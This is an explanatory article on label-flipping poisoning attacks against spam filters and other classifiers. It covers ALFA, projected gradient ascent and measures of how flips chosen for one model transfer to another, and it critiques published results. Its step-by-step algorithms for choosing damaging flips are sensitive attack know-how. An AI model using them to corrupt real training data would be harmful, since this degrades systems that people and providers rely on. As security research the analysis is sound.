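# Do label-flipping attacks on training data transfer between support vector machines, logistic regression and other models?

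## What is a label-contamination attack, and what counts as transfer?

Users of a collaborative spam filter mark messages as spam or legitimate, and the mail provider periodically retrains the filter on these labels. Anyone who controls a few accounts can mislabel mail on purpose. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, describe the extreme case, in which an adversary flags every legitimate message as spam while the provider is collecting training data, and the resulting filter may block all legitimate mail.

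In a label-contamination attack, the attacker changes some of the labels in a training set, the "right answers" from which a model learns, and leaves the inputs (the messages, in the case of a spam filter) untouched. With only two classes, changing a label means flipping it, so many authors call this label flipping. As settings other than spam, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, point to crowdsourcing platforms, where strangers label data for pay, and to the film ratings that Netflix users supply.

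Unlike the provider, the attacker usually does not know what kind of model the filter is. It could be a support vector machine, a logistic regression or a decision tree, and the label flips that do the most harm to one of these may not do the most harm to another. The attacker can choose a model, work out which flips harm it, and hope that the same flips harm the provider's model too. The question is how often this works, and why.

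### The models under attack

Much of the work on this question concerns models that share one training recipe, empirical risk minimisation. The training set holds n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a list of numbers describing an example (word counts in a message, say) and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. A linear model computes a score f(x) = wᵀx + b and predicts the sign of that score. Training means finding the weights w and the offset b that minimise

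C · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖²

The loss L measures how badly the score fits the label. The second term penalises large weights, and the regularisation parameter C sets the balance between the two. A small C means strong regularisation, which keeps the weights close to zero even when this worsens the fit.

The three linear models that Zhao and colleagues attack differ only in their loss function L. Each loss depends only on the margin m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the point moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. Flipping the label changes m to −m. The table gives each loss at four margins, using natural logarithms.

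| Model | Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | hinge: max{0, 1 − m} | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | logistic: log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Least-squares SVM (LS-SVM) | squared: (1 − m)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues mistakenly call the last of these the "squared hinge loss". The squared hinge loss is max{0, 1 − m}², which is zero for every margin m above 1. Their formula has no such cut-off. Because y² = 1, it equals (y − f(x))², the squared loss of ordinary regression, which is also the loss that defines the LS-SVM. Under the squared loss, a correctly classified point with m = 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a misclassified point with m = −1.

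The hinge loss is flat at zero for margins above 1, so deleting a training point with margin m > 1 would not change the SVM's solution. The trained weights are a sum, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C, and the points with αᵢ above zero are the support vectors that give the SVM its name. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* treats this reliance on a subset of the data as a security risk when an attacker can alter labels. A correctly labelled point at m = 3 has no influence, but flipping its label moves it to m = −3, where its hinge loss is 4, and it will probably become a support vector on retraining. The logistic loss has no flat part, so every training point has at least a little influence on logistic regression.

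An SVM needs only inner products between examples, both to train and to predict. One can therefore replace xᵀx′ with a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that equals an inner product in some larger space. The SVM's boundary is linear in that space but can curve in the original one. This literature often uses the polynomial kernel and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which treats two points as similar only when they are close together.

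### What the attacker may change, and to what end

An attacker who could rewrite every label could produce almost any model, so studies impose a budget B, the largest number of flips allowed. The attacker sets zᵢ = 1 for each label to flip and zᵢ = 0 for the rest, subject to Σᵢzᵢ ≤ B. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert let some flips use more of the budget than others, but in their experiments every flip uses the same amount. Finding the best set of flips is hard because each candidate set leads to a different trained model, and with 20 flips among 300 points there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ candidates. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search of that size on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

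Zhao and colleagues distinguish availability attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, from integrity attacks, which aim to produce chosen predictions on chosen inputs. For example, a spammer may want certain spam messages to pass as regular mail. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction between "untargeted" and "targeted" attacks. The distinction matters for transfer because label flips could lower an unknown filter's accuracy without getting a particular message through it. Evidence about availability attacks therefore doesn't establish whether integrity attacks transfer.

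Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data. Another kind inserts new training points. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, injected crafted points that raised an SVM's test error, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. An attacker who inserts points can choose both inputs and labels, so results about one kind of attack may not hold for the other. For example, earlier theory recommended bounded kernels because they limit how far an extreme input can pull an SVM, but Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, found that these kernels did not help against label flips, which leave the inputs unchanged.

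In a test-time attack, by contrast, the model is already trained, and the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The idea of transfer first became established in work on these attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, altered images of handwritten digits to fool a logistic regression, and found that an SVM misclassified 91.43% of the altered images and a decision tree 87.42%. They measured transfer as the share of inputs made to fool one model that a second model also gets wrong. This measure does not apply to poisoning, because a flipped label is part of the second model's training data rather than an input it classifies, and the label's effect is spread over all later predictions.

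### Attacks on SVMs with full knowledge

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced label-flipping attacks on SVMs in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), but they did not study transfer. Their method uses a rule of thumb to generate many candidate sets of flips and keeps the set that raises the test error most. The rule favours points that an SVM trained on the clean labels classifies with confidence, and it coordinates the flips in the two classes so that the decision boundary rotates.

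Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used optimisation instead of guessing. Their algorithm, ALFA (Adversarial Label Flip Attack), looks for labels that fit badly under the SVM trained on the true labels but fit well under the SVM trained on the contaminated ones, rather than maximising test error directly. Retraining on such labels will move the boundary a long way. ALFA first trains an SVM on the true labels and records each point's hinge loss with its label kept and with its label flipped. It then gives each point a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the point counts as flipped. It alternates between adjusting these numbers with the SVM held fixed (a linear program) and retraining the SVM on the partly flipped data with the numbers held fixed (a quadratic program). The process usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds, after which ALFA flips the labels with the highest numbers until it reaches the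 budget.

On artificial data with 100 training points, 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised the test error of an RBF-kernel SVM from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later revised both earlier attacks and added two more, one of which uses gradient ascent on the attacker's objective. On five real datasets with 20% of labels flipped, their four attacks raised the error close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing, while random flips and two other simple strategies hardly reached 30%.

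Researchers in this line of work all assumed an attacker with full knowledge, who has the training data and knows the learning algorithm. That assumption is reasonable for estimating worst-case damage, but it is of little use for judging what an outsider with a few email accounts could do. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left attackers with limited knowledge to future work.

### Three measures of transfer

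An attacker might know that the victim is an SVM but not its value of C, or might see only part of the training data. Zhao and colleagues instead withhold only the type of model. Their attacker still has the whole training set with its true labels, so "black-box" in their title refers only to the model. The attacker picks a surrogate model, computes label flips for it by projected gradient ascent (a method of repeated small improvements), and applies them to the data on which the provider trains the victim. The attack is matched if the surrogate and victim are the same type of model, and transferred if they are different types.

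Zhao and colleagues report the victim's accuracy after the attack, but a victim at 65% may have started at 90% or at 70%, and careless labelling might have lowered its accuracy just as much. The attack's effect can be measured from four accuracies for the same victim, using the same correctly labelled test data and the same budget for every attack: A₀ after training on clean labels, A_R after random flips, A_T after the transferred attack and A_M after the matched attack. The transferred attack lowers accuracy by A₀ − A_T. Its share of the matched attack's damage is (A₀ − A_T)/(A₀ − A_M), and its damage beyond random flips is A_R − A_T.

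These can disagree completely. In the following invented example, the attacker computes flips for a linear SVM, and the victims are three other models. Accuracies are in per cent and differences in percentage points.

| Victim | A₀ | A_R | A_T | A_M | Accuracy lost | Share kept | Beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90 | 86 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 16 |
| RBF-kernel SVM | 90 | 67 | 65 | 60 | 25 | 83% | 2 |
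| LS-SVM | 80 | 79 | 72 | 71 | 8 | 89% | 7 |

The RBF-kernel SVM loses the most accuracy, 25 points, but random flips would have caused 23 of them, so the attacker's choice of flips added almost nothing. The transferred attack keeps the largest share of the matched attack's damage on the LS-SVM, mainly because the matched attack was weak too. Choosing flips instead of making them at random adds the most damage on logistic regression, though an attacker who had known the model could have doubled the damage. A provider worried about its filter will care about the accuracy lost. The damage beyond random flips is a better measure of whether flips tuned to one model also harm another, and the share kept then shows how much damage the attacker gives up by not knowing the victim model.

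Comparing an attack with random flips matters because some victims are fragile under any label noise, so a large drop in their accuracy is weak evidence of transfer. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured how many labels each strategy must flip to push an SVM to 50% error. On the dataset "acoustic", with 200 training points and a linear kernel, random flipping required 41.5% of the labels and ALFA 17.3%. With the RBF kernel, the figures were only 16.3% and 7.1%.

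Each measure also has practical problems. The share kept requires a matched attack, and Zhao and colleagues computed none for decision trees, nearest neighbours or naive Bayes, which appear in their experiments only as victims. The share can also exceed 100%, because the available algorithms do not guarantee the best flips, and a transferred attack may do more damage than a poor matched one. The damage beyond random flips depends on how the random baseline is chosen. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues keep the best of 10 random draws, and Zhao and colleagues, in their tests on SVMs, keep the best of 50. The damage will look smaller against the best of 50 draws than against an average draw.

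### Who studied transfer first

Zhao and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study the transferability of poisoning attacks. At least one earlier paper, which they do not cite, counts against this claim. *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) presented an "algorithm-independent" way of poisoning medical datasets and tested it on six learning algorithms and five datasets. The attacker adds data instead of flipping labels. The attack can work with only summary statistics of the training set, and in some cases without any access to it, though less effectively.

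So the idea of poisoning many kinds of model with one general method, and with little inside knowledge, is older than 2017. Transfer is a narrower claim than algorithm-independence. It means that poison computed for one model harms another model that was not used to compute it. A procedure may work on six algorithms because it exploits something common to all of them, or because the attacker runs it afresh for each. Zhao and colleagues' claim probably holds for the transfer of label flips, but it is less secure for poisoning attacks in general, which is how they worded it.

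## How does projected gradient ascent choose which labels to flip?

An attacker who wants to transfer an attack first needs flips that harm the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues set up the search for these flips as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty on whatever labels the provider has. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the labels, taking into account how training will respond:

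maximise over z: U = cos(w, w∗) = wᵀw∗ / (‖w‖ · ‖w∗‖)

where w minimises C · Σᵢ L(y′ᵢ, wᵀxᵢ) + ½‖w‖², with y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), each zᵢ either 0 or 1, and Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ B

The contaminated label y′ᵢ equals yᵢ when zᵢ = 0 and −yᵢ when zᵢ = 1. The vector w∗ holds the target weights, which the attacker wants the provider's model to have. Zhao and colleagues add a constant 1 to every input, so the offset b becomes one of the weights in w. The cosine is 1 when w and w∗ point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the length of w, which is reasonable because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction.

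This kind of nested problem is called bilevel. Mei and Zhu (2015) had already posed training-set attacks this way in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, with an attacker who steers the victim towards a chosen linear model. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also started from a bilevel problem for ALFA, but their attacker's objective was the victim's loss on a test set. Zhao and colleagues' 2017 version covers several kinds of model and any target the attacker can express as w∗.

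### The target weights

In an integrity attack, the attacker has some test inputs and a label they want each one to receive. A spammer might label a few spam messages legitimate and add other mail whose classification doesn't matter to them. The attacker trains a linear classifier on these pairs and uses its weights as w∗. The wanted labels can follow any rule, but w∗ only approximates that rule linearly. If no linear classifier can produce all the wanted labels, some inputs will not receive theirs even at a cosine of 1 with w∗.

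For an availability attack, the attacker takes the provider's training set, reverses every label and trains on the result. Zhao and colleagues do not comment on what this produces, but a short derivation shows that w∗ is simply the clean model with the sign of every weight reversed. The loss depends only on y·wᵀx, which stays the same if y and w both change sign, and the penalty ½‖w‖² does not depend on the sign of w either. So if w₀ minimises the training objective on the clean labels, −w₀ minimises it on the reversed ones. (This assumes that the attacker fits w∗ with the same loss and the same C as the surrogate.)

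The attacker therefore maximises −cos(w, w₀), which turns the weights as far as possible from the clean ones. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used the same idea three years earlier in alfa-tilt, their revision of the 2011 rule-of-thumb attack on SVMs. (The formula in their paper maximises the cosine between the clean and contaminated weights, which would keep the two models aligned, but the text makes clear that they want the boundary to rotate.) They used the angle as a stand-in for test error and justified this with earlier work that assumed data spread uniformly in feature space.

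Real data are not spread uniformly, so rotating w by a large angle does not always reduce accuracy much. For example, if a word occurs in one message in a thousand, flips that give it a very large weight rotate w by a large angle but change the predictions for only about 0.1% of messages.

### The algorithm

Instead of trying every allowed set of flips, projected gradient ascent (PGA) lets each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, as a score for how promising the flip is, and improves the scores step by step:

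1. Give every label a random score zᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Flip the B labels with the highest scores and train the surrogate on the result.
3. Estimate how U would change with each score, and move the scores a small step in the direction that raises U.
4. Project the scores back into the allowed range: cut each one to between 0 and 1, then, if they add up to more than B, shrink them until they add up to B.
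5. Go back to the true labels, flip the B labels that now have the highest scores, and retrain.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the scores settle or the run reaches its iteration limit, and return the last set of labels.

Suppose there are four labels and a budget of 2, and a step produces the scores 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2. The projection first limits them to the allowed range, giving 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 2.5. It then subtracts about 0.17 from each positive score to bring the total down to 2, and the algorithm flips the first two labels, which have the highest scores. Because the projection subtracts the same amount from every positive score, it hardly affects the ranking, which depends mainly on each label's random starting score and the gradient it has accumulated since.

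Step 2 corrects an apparent slip in the pseudocode in Zhao and colleagues' paper, which goes down the ranking and keeps flipping labels as long as the sum of the scores is at most B. If that sum is a running total, the rule would flip every label, because after projection the scores of all n labels add up to at most B. The pseudocode for ALFA has the same rule, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues replaced it with a count of flips when they revised ALFA in 2014. Zhao and colleagues presumably meant a count too.

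PGA also returns the labels from its last round, even if an earlier round did better. Alfa-cr, the gradient method of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, keeps the best scores it has found.

### The gradient

Step 3 needs the derivative of U with respect to each score. Changing a score changes a label, changing the label changes the trained weights, and changing the weights changes the cosine, so the chain rule gives three factors:

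∂U/∂zᵢ = (∂U/∂w) · (∂w/∂y′ᵢ) · (∂y′ᵢ/∂zᵢ)

The last factor is −2yᵢ, and the first follows from the formula for the cosine. The middle one is hard, because w is the outcome of a whole training run. Zhao and colleagues use the fact that the trained weights of all these models are a weighted sum of the training inputs, w = Σᵢ αᵢy′ᵢxᵢ. They differentiate this sum as if the αᵢ, which they call dual variables, did not depend on the labels:

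∂w/∂y′ᵢ ≈ αᵢxᵢ

They leave the three factors separate. Multiplied out, they give a simple rule:

∂U/∂zᵢ ≈ −2αᵢ · yᵢ · gᵀxᵢ, with g = (w∗/‖w∗‖ − U · w/‖w‖) / ‖w‖

The vector g is the component of the target direction perpendicular to the current weights w, so w has to turn toward g. When αᵢ is positive, PGA raises the score of a point whose true label disagrees with the sign of gᵀxᵢ and lowers the score of a point whose true label agrees with it. The change is largest for points where both αᵢ and |gᵀxᵢ| are large.

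This fits a demonstration in which Zhao and colleagues ran integrity attacks on 100 artificial two-dimensional points, with an arbitrary target. With 20 flips, PGA brought the boundaries of all five surrogates (the three linear models, an SVM with a polynomial kernel and one with an RBF kernel) very close to the target. The flipped points formed two clusters, and most were extreme points rather than ones near the centre of the data. PGA flipped nearly the same points for each model, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign of transfer. Since g depends mostly on a target the models share, some of this similarity would be expected even if the models responded quite differently to flips.

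For availability attacks, the formula also shows that PGA cannot start from the clean labels. There w = w₀ and w∗ = −w₀, so no part of the target lies at right angles to the weights, g is zero, and every score has a gradient of zero. The approximation is not to blame. The cosine is at its lowest possible value, −1, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. An attacker who started from the clean labels would therefore stay there, and the random scores in step 1 are a necessity. (An integrity attack rarely has this problem, because its target seldom points exactly away from the clean weights.)

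Runs from different random starts can end at different sets of flips, which is probably why every PGA attack in the paper is the best of 50 runs. Zhao and colleagues don't give a reason, or say whether "best" refers to the cosine, the surrogate's accuracy or the victim's accuracy.

### What happens when α is held fixed

Changing a label also changes the αᵢ. Earlier researchers had computed this effect by implicit differentiation, a method that Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues summarise in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). Training ends where the slope of the training objective is zero. If the labels change slightly, the slope at the new solution must also be zero, and this condition determines how the solution moves. Mei and Zhu used the method for SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues point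 out that it works only for a limited class of models, excluding neural networks, because the computation is demanding. In alfa-cr, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues applied the method to label flips. Their gradient includes the change in α, which requires solving a system of linear equations at each step.

The worked example below, which is not from any of these papers, shows how much this omission affects PGA's approximation. It uses one feature, no offset and three training points: x = 1 and x = 3 with label +1, and x = −1 with label −1. With C = ½, one can solve the training problem for each loss exactly or numerically. The table compares the change in w that PGA's approximation predicts for a flip, −2αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with the actual change after retraining.

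| Model | w on clean labels | Flip x = 3: predicted change | Flip x = 3: actual change | Flip x = 1: predicted change | Flip x = 1: actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.00 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | −0.45 | −0.69 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| LS-SVM | 0.42 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −1.17 | −0.17 |

For all three models, flipping the point at x = 3 makes w negative and so reverses every prediction, while flipping the point at x = 1 only weakens the model. The approximation ranks the two flips correctly for logistic regression. For the SVM it predicts no effect from the more harmful flip, and for the LS-SVM it predicts that this flip would strengthen the model. (With a single feature the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the example tests the approximation of the weights and not the whole of PGA.)

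The errors come from the values of αᵢ. In logistic regression, αᵢ = C/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the point's margin, so every point has a positive αᵢ and a usable gradient, though the gradient is small when m is large. In the LS-SVM, αᵢ = 2C(1 − m), which is negative when m is above 1. For those points, PGA gets the wrong sign for a flip's effect on the weights. In the SVM, αᵢ = 0 for every point with a margin above 1, so those points get no gradient.

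A more exact gradient would not help for the SVM. If the label of the point at x = 3 moved from 1 to 0.9, its margin would fall from 3 to 2.7, its hinge loss would still be zero, and training would return the same weights. The true derivative is therefore also zero, and the formulas for alfa-cr imply that its fuller gradient is zero for these points too. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but a flip changes the label from 1 to −1.

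The older attack that became alfa-tilt instead favours points with αᵢ = 0, because flipping them is likely to turn them into support vectors. There is some evidence that this works for linear SVMs. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested a "furthest-first" rule, which flips the points furthest from the boundary. With 200 training points and a linear kernel, it needed fewer flips than ALFA to push the error to 50% on four of ten datasets, and the same number on one other. With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed fewer flips on all ten.

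PGA flips points that have no gradient mostly through its random start. With a budget of 30%, every point has a 30% chance of starting out flipped. If a flipped point lies far on the wrong side for its new label, retraining will usually give it a positive αᵢ, and it then has a gradient that can keep or undo the flip. A point that starts unflipped with αᵢ = 0 keeps its starting score, except for what the projection subtracts. PGA is therefore better at rejecting bad flips than at finding good ones, which is another reason why 50 runs help. They help less when the budget is small, because with a budget of 5%, a given point has about an 8% chance of never starting out flipped in 50 runs.

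### Kernels

For a kernel SVM, PGA needs the weights in the larger space where the boundary is linear. Zhao and colleagues write φ(x) for the position of x in that space and replace xᵢ with φ(xᵢ) throughout, so the approximation becomes ∂w/∂y′ᵢ ≈ αᵢφ(xᵢ). The attacker also learns w∗ in that space.

A polynomial kernel causes no difficulty in principle, because its φ(x) is a finite list of products of the original features, but the list can be long. For a kernel of degree 2 with a constant term, the 57 features of Spambase, a public dataset of spam and legitimate email, become 1,711, and the 300 features of W8a, another test dataset, become 45,451.

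The RBF kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with random Fourier features. The attacker draws q random vectors ω₁, …, ω_q (for the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), each component comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ) and represents x by the 2q numbers sin(ωⱼᵀx) and cos(ωⱼᵀx). Since sin a · sin b + cos a · cos b = cos(a − b), the inner product of two such lists is a sum of the terms cos(ωⱼᵀ(x − x′)). Their average over many random vectors approaches the kernel. (The features as written in the paper lack the factor 1/√q that turns the sum into an average.)

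This adds another error. For two points far apart, the RBF kernel is almost zero, while the approximation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2q), or 0.05 if q = 200. Zhao and colleagues do not give their value of q, so it is hard to say how much this matters. But their attack on the RBF-kernel SVM involves one more approximation than their attacks on linear models, which could make the RBF kernel look like a worse surrogate than it is.

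### Comparison with random flips and ALFA

Zhao and colleagues report that PGA did significantly more damage than random flips or ALFA in availability attacks on SVMs. On their 10,000-point version of W8a, PGA reduced the SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels.

The reported accuracy is for the training set, not new data. This can exaggerate the damage, because a model that only memorised the flipped labels would score badly on the training set but do well on new inputs. Memorising cannot explain the whole result on W8a, however. The accuracy is almost certainly measured against the true labels, since training is unlikely to produce a model that contradicts 70% of the labels it was trained on. A model with 30% accuracy gets 70% of the points wrong, and at most 30% of the points were flipped. So at least 40% of the points kept their true labels and were still misclassified,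 which is more than half of the unflipped points.

PGA's result is exactly the worst case for a simpler learner that minimises the number of errors on the labels it receives. The clean model agrees with 90% of the true labels, so it agrees with at least 60% of the contaminated ones, and the learner will choose a model that does no worse than this. At most 30 of those 60 percentage points can come from flipped labels. The other 30 or more must come from true labels, so the chosen model's accuracy cannot fall below 30%. An SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, so this limit does not strictly apply to it, but there was probably little room for a better attack on W8a with that budget.

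PGA's result is the best of 50 runs, and so is the random baseline's, but ALFA always starts from the same point and so gives only one answer. If the results of separate runs followed a normal distribution, the best of 50 would on average be more than two standard deviations better than a typical run. Zhao and colleagues don't report PGA's typical run, so we can't tell how much of its lead over ALFA comes from the gradient and how much from the repetition. They also didn't compare PGA with the furthest-first rule, which takes almost no computation and is competitive with ALFA on linear SVMs.

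PGA is faster than ALFA because it trains only one ordinary classifier per round, which LIBLINEAR, a standard software package, does efficiently for linear models. ALFA instead solves linear and quadratic programs in every round, and each program contains every training point twice, once with each label. Solving them took about 3 seconds in total for 300 points, but for W8a each program would contain 20,000 labelled points. Computing PGA's gradient adds little time, because its multiplied-out form requires only one inner product per point.

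Zhao and colleagues give no running times. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues later measured 193 seconds per iteration for PGA on logistic regression, compared with 21 seconds for the faster of their own two optimised methods, in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021). They say PGA is slow because it trains in terms of the αᵢ, which is inefficient when there are more points than features, and because it multiplies large matrices to compute the gradient. The inner-product form avoids those matrix multiplications, so a better implementation could probably be faster, though it would still need 50 runs.

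### No guarantee of the best flips

Zhao and colleagues call PGA's attacks "near-optimal", but they prove no bound on how far its flips may be from the best ones. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the underlying problem for SVMs as NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. PGA uses an approximate gradient, optimizes an angle instead of the error rate, and picks flips by ranking scores. Each of these can make it miss the best set of flips.

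Gradient methods for poisoning commonly lack such guarantees. Biggio and colleagues used a more careful gradient to insert poisoned points, and claimed only that it reliably finds "good local maxima" of the error. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) identifies a family of NP-hard attacks in which the harm is submodular, meaning that each further change adds no more harm than it would have added earlier. In these attacks, always picking the most harmful next change provably gives a result not too far from the best. Zhao and colleagues do not show that their objective is submodular, and it may well not be, since the coordinated flips of alfa-tilt suggest that flips can reinforce each other.

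In practice, other methods sometimes find more harmful flips than PGA. With 30% of the labels flipped on the Australian credit dataset, Vasu and colleagues' method raised the error of logistic regression to 54.5%, compared with 30.6% for PGA. In Zhao and colleagues' own results on the Skin dataset, a linear SVM kept 56% accuracy under the flips that PGA had computed for it, but only 46% under the flips computed for an LS-SVM.

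A weak matched attack makes transfer look stronger than it is, because it inflates the share of damage kept. Suppose a transferred attack lowers a victim's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and the matched attack that PGA found lowers it to 50%. The share kept is then 75%. If the best possible flips would have lowered accuracy to 30%, the transferred attack kept only half of the achievable damage.

If PGA searches poorly on the surrogate model, transfer can look worse than it is. On Spambase, a polynomial-kernel SVM still had 76% accuracy after the flips PGA chose for it, but only 62% after the flips PGA chose for a linear SVM. The flips chosen for the polynomial model also did little harm to linear models. This is weak evidence that good flips would fail to transfer, because PGA had not found good flips for the polynomial model.

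An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can pick whichever of the 50 runs does the most harm to the surrogate, but can't tell which does the most harm to the victim. If Zhao and colleagues chose the run by the victim's accuracy, their results would overstate how well a real attacker's transferred attacks would work.

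## Do flips chosen for one model harm the others in published tests?

Zhao and colleagues used PGA to compute flips for their five surrogates, the three linear models and the SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. They then trained eight victims on each set of contaminated labels. Five victims were of the same types as the surrogates, and the other three were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which gives a point the majority label of the training points closest to it) and naive Bayes (which weighs each feature as if it were unrelated to the others). Each attack aimed to lower overall accuracy and could flip 30% of the training labels.

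The three datasets were Australian (690 credit applications with 14 features), Spambase (4,601 emails with 57 features) and Skin (5,000 pixels with 3 colour values, labelled as skin or non-skin). The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the linear SVM and logistic regression when the flips were chosen for that model and when they were chosen for the other. Lower accuracy means a more harmful attack.

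| Dataset | Logistic regression, matched attack | Logistic regression, flips for the SVM | SVM, matched attack | SVM, flips for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| Spambase | 48 | 47 | 45 | 54 |
| Skin | 59 | 59 | 56 | 57 |

Flips chosen for a linear SVM lowered logistic regression's accuracy by at most two percentage points less than flips chosen for logistic regression itself, and on Spambase they lowered it slightly more. Flips transferred less well in the other direction. Those chosen for logistic regression left the SVM more accurate than flips chosen for the SVM itself, by 15 points on Australian, 9 on Spambase and 1 on Skin.

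As on W8a, the victim models' accuracy fell below the 70% that reproducing only the false labels would have given. Logistic regression trained on the flips chosen for the SVM also misclassified points whose labels had not been flipped, and these points made up at least 15% of the whole dataset on Australian, 23% on Spambase and 11% on Skin.

Results for the LS-SVM are similar. The 18 transferred attacks among the three linear models left the victims with an average accuracy of 52%, compared with 47% for the nine matched attacks. Zhao and colleagues call the two "comparable", and Goldblum and colleagues repeat the finding in their survey, describing PGA as effective "even against black-box linear models".

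In one exception, on Skin, flips computed for the polynomial-kernel SVM cut logistic regression's accuracy to 60%, almost as low as with flips computed for logistic regression itself, but left the linear SVM at 90%. The LS-SVM was in between, at 69%. The same flips can therefore harm one linear model much more than another, so the close agreement in the table above must depend partly on which flips PGA picked, and not only on the two victims being linear.

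### Estimating the missing baselines

Zhao and colleagues don't report clean accuracies or results for random flips in these experiments. Their figures alone therefore aren't enough to calculate the share of the damage that carries over to other models, or how much more damage the chosen flips do than random ones. Both can be estimated using outside information.

Vasu and colleagues trained logistic regression on datasets with the same names and sizes, and its clean accuracy was 87.8% on Australian, 93.2% on Spambase and 91.7% on Skin, though their 5,000 Skin pixels may not be the same ones. With these figures, flips chosen for the SVM did 94%, 102% and 100% as much damage to logistic regression as the matched attack. If the linear SVM's clean accuracy was about the same, flips chosen for logistic regression did 69%, 81% and 97% as much damage to the SVM as the matched attack. Raising or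 lowering the SVM's assumed clean accuracy on Australian by five points changes the 69% only to 72% or 65%.

Random flips are easiest to analyse for the LS-SVM because its trained weights are a linear function of the labels: w = My′, where the matrix M depends only on the inputs and on C. If each label y flips with probability 0.3, its average value becomes 0.7y − 0.3y = 0.4y. The average weights are therefore 0.4 times the clean weights, and shrinking all the weights equally changes no prediction.

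A single random draw will vary around that average. With k features and n points, the standard deviation of a typical training point's score is at most about √(0.84(k + 1)/n), or 0.03 on Skin, 0.10 on Spambase and 0.14 on Australian. A point with a clean score of 1 still has an average score of 0.4 after the flips, so random flips would rarely change its classification and would mostly affect points that were already close to the boundary. Attacks transferred from the other linear models brought the LS-SVM down to between 42% and 58%, so nearly all of that damage must come from the choice of flips.

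No such exact formula exists for the SVM or logistic regression, but there is some experimental evidence for logistic regression. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that random flips were consistently weaker than optimised ones when several participants trained a logistic regression together. The transferred attacks between linear models therefore probably did much more harm than careless labelling would have, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure this directly.

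### How strong were the matched attacks?

Some of the matched attacks behind these shares were poor, which makes transfer look stronger than it is. On Skin, the flips for the LS-SVM beat the matched attack on the linear SVM, as mentioned earlier, and also on logistic regression (52% against 59%) and the polynomial-kernel SVM (50% against 52%). Across the three datasets, 5 of the 18 transferred attacks between linear models beat the matched one.

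Flips chosen for another model did less damage than the strongest matched attacks. On Australian, PGA cut the accuracy of the LS-SVM to 25% and of the linear SVM to 40%. Assuming both models had the same clean accuracy as logistic regression, flips chosen for the other linear models did only 63% to 73% as much damage. On Skin, the matched attacks left the SVM and logistic regression at 56% and 59%, and transferred flips did 97% to 128% as much damage. Some of the apparently perfect transfer is therefore probably due to weak searches for the matched attack. With a better search method, an attacker who guesses the wrong model might lose a quarter or a third of the possible damage, though that estimate rests on two victims and one dataset.

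Zhao and colleagues also report only the best of 50 runs for each attack, with no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment. When Vasu and colleagues reran PGA on logistic regression, again flipping 30% of the labels, the attack was much weaker on two of the three datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy after PGA, Zhao's experiments | Accuracy after PGA, the rerun |
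|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 69.4 |
| Spambase | 48 | 62.3 |
| Skin | 59 | 60.8 |

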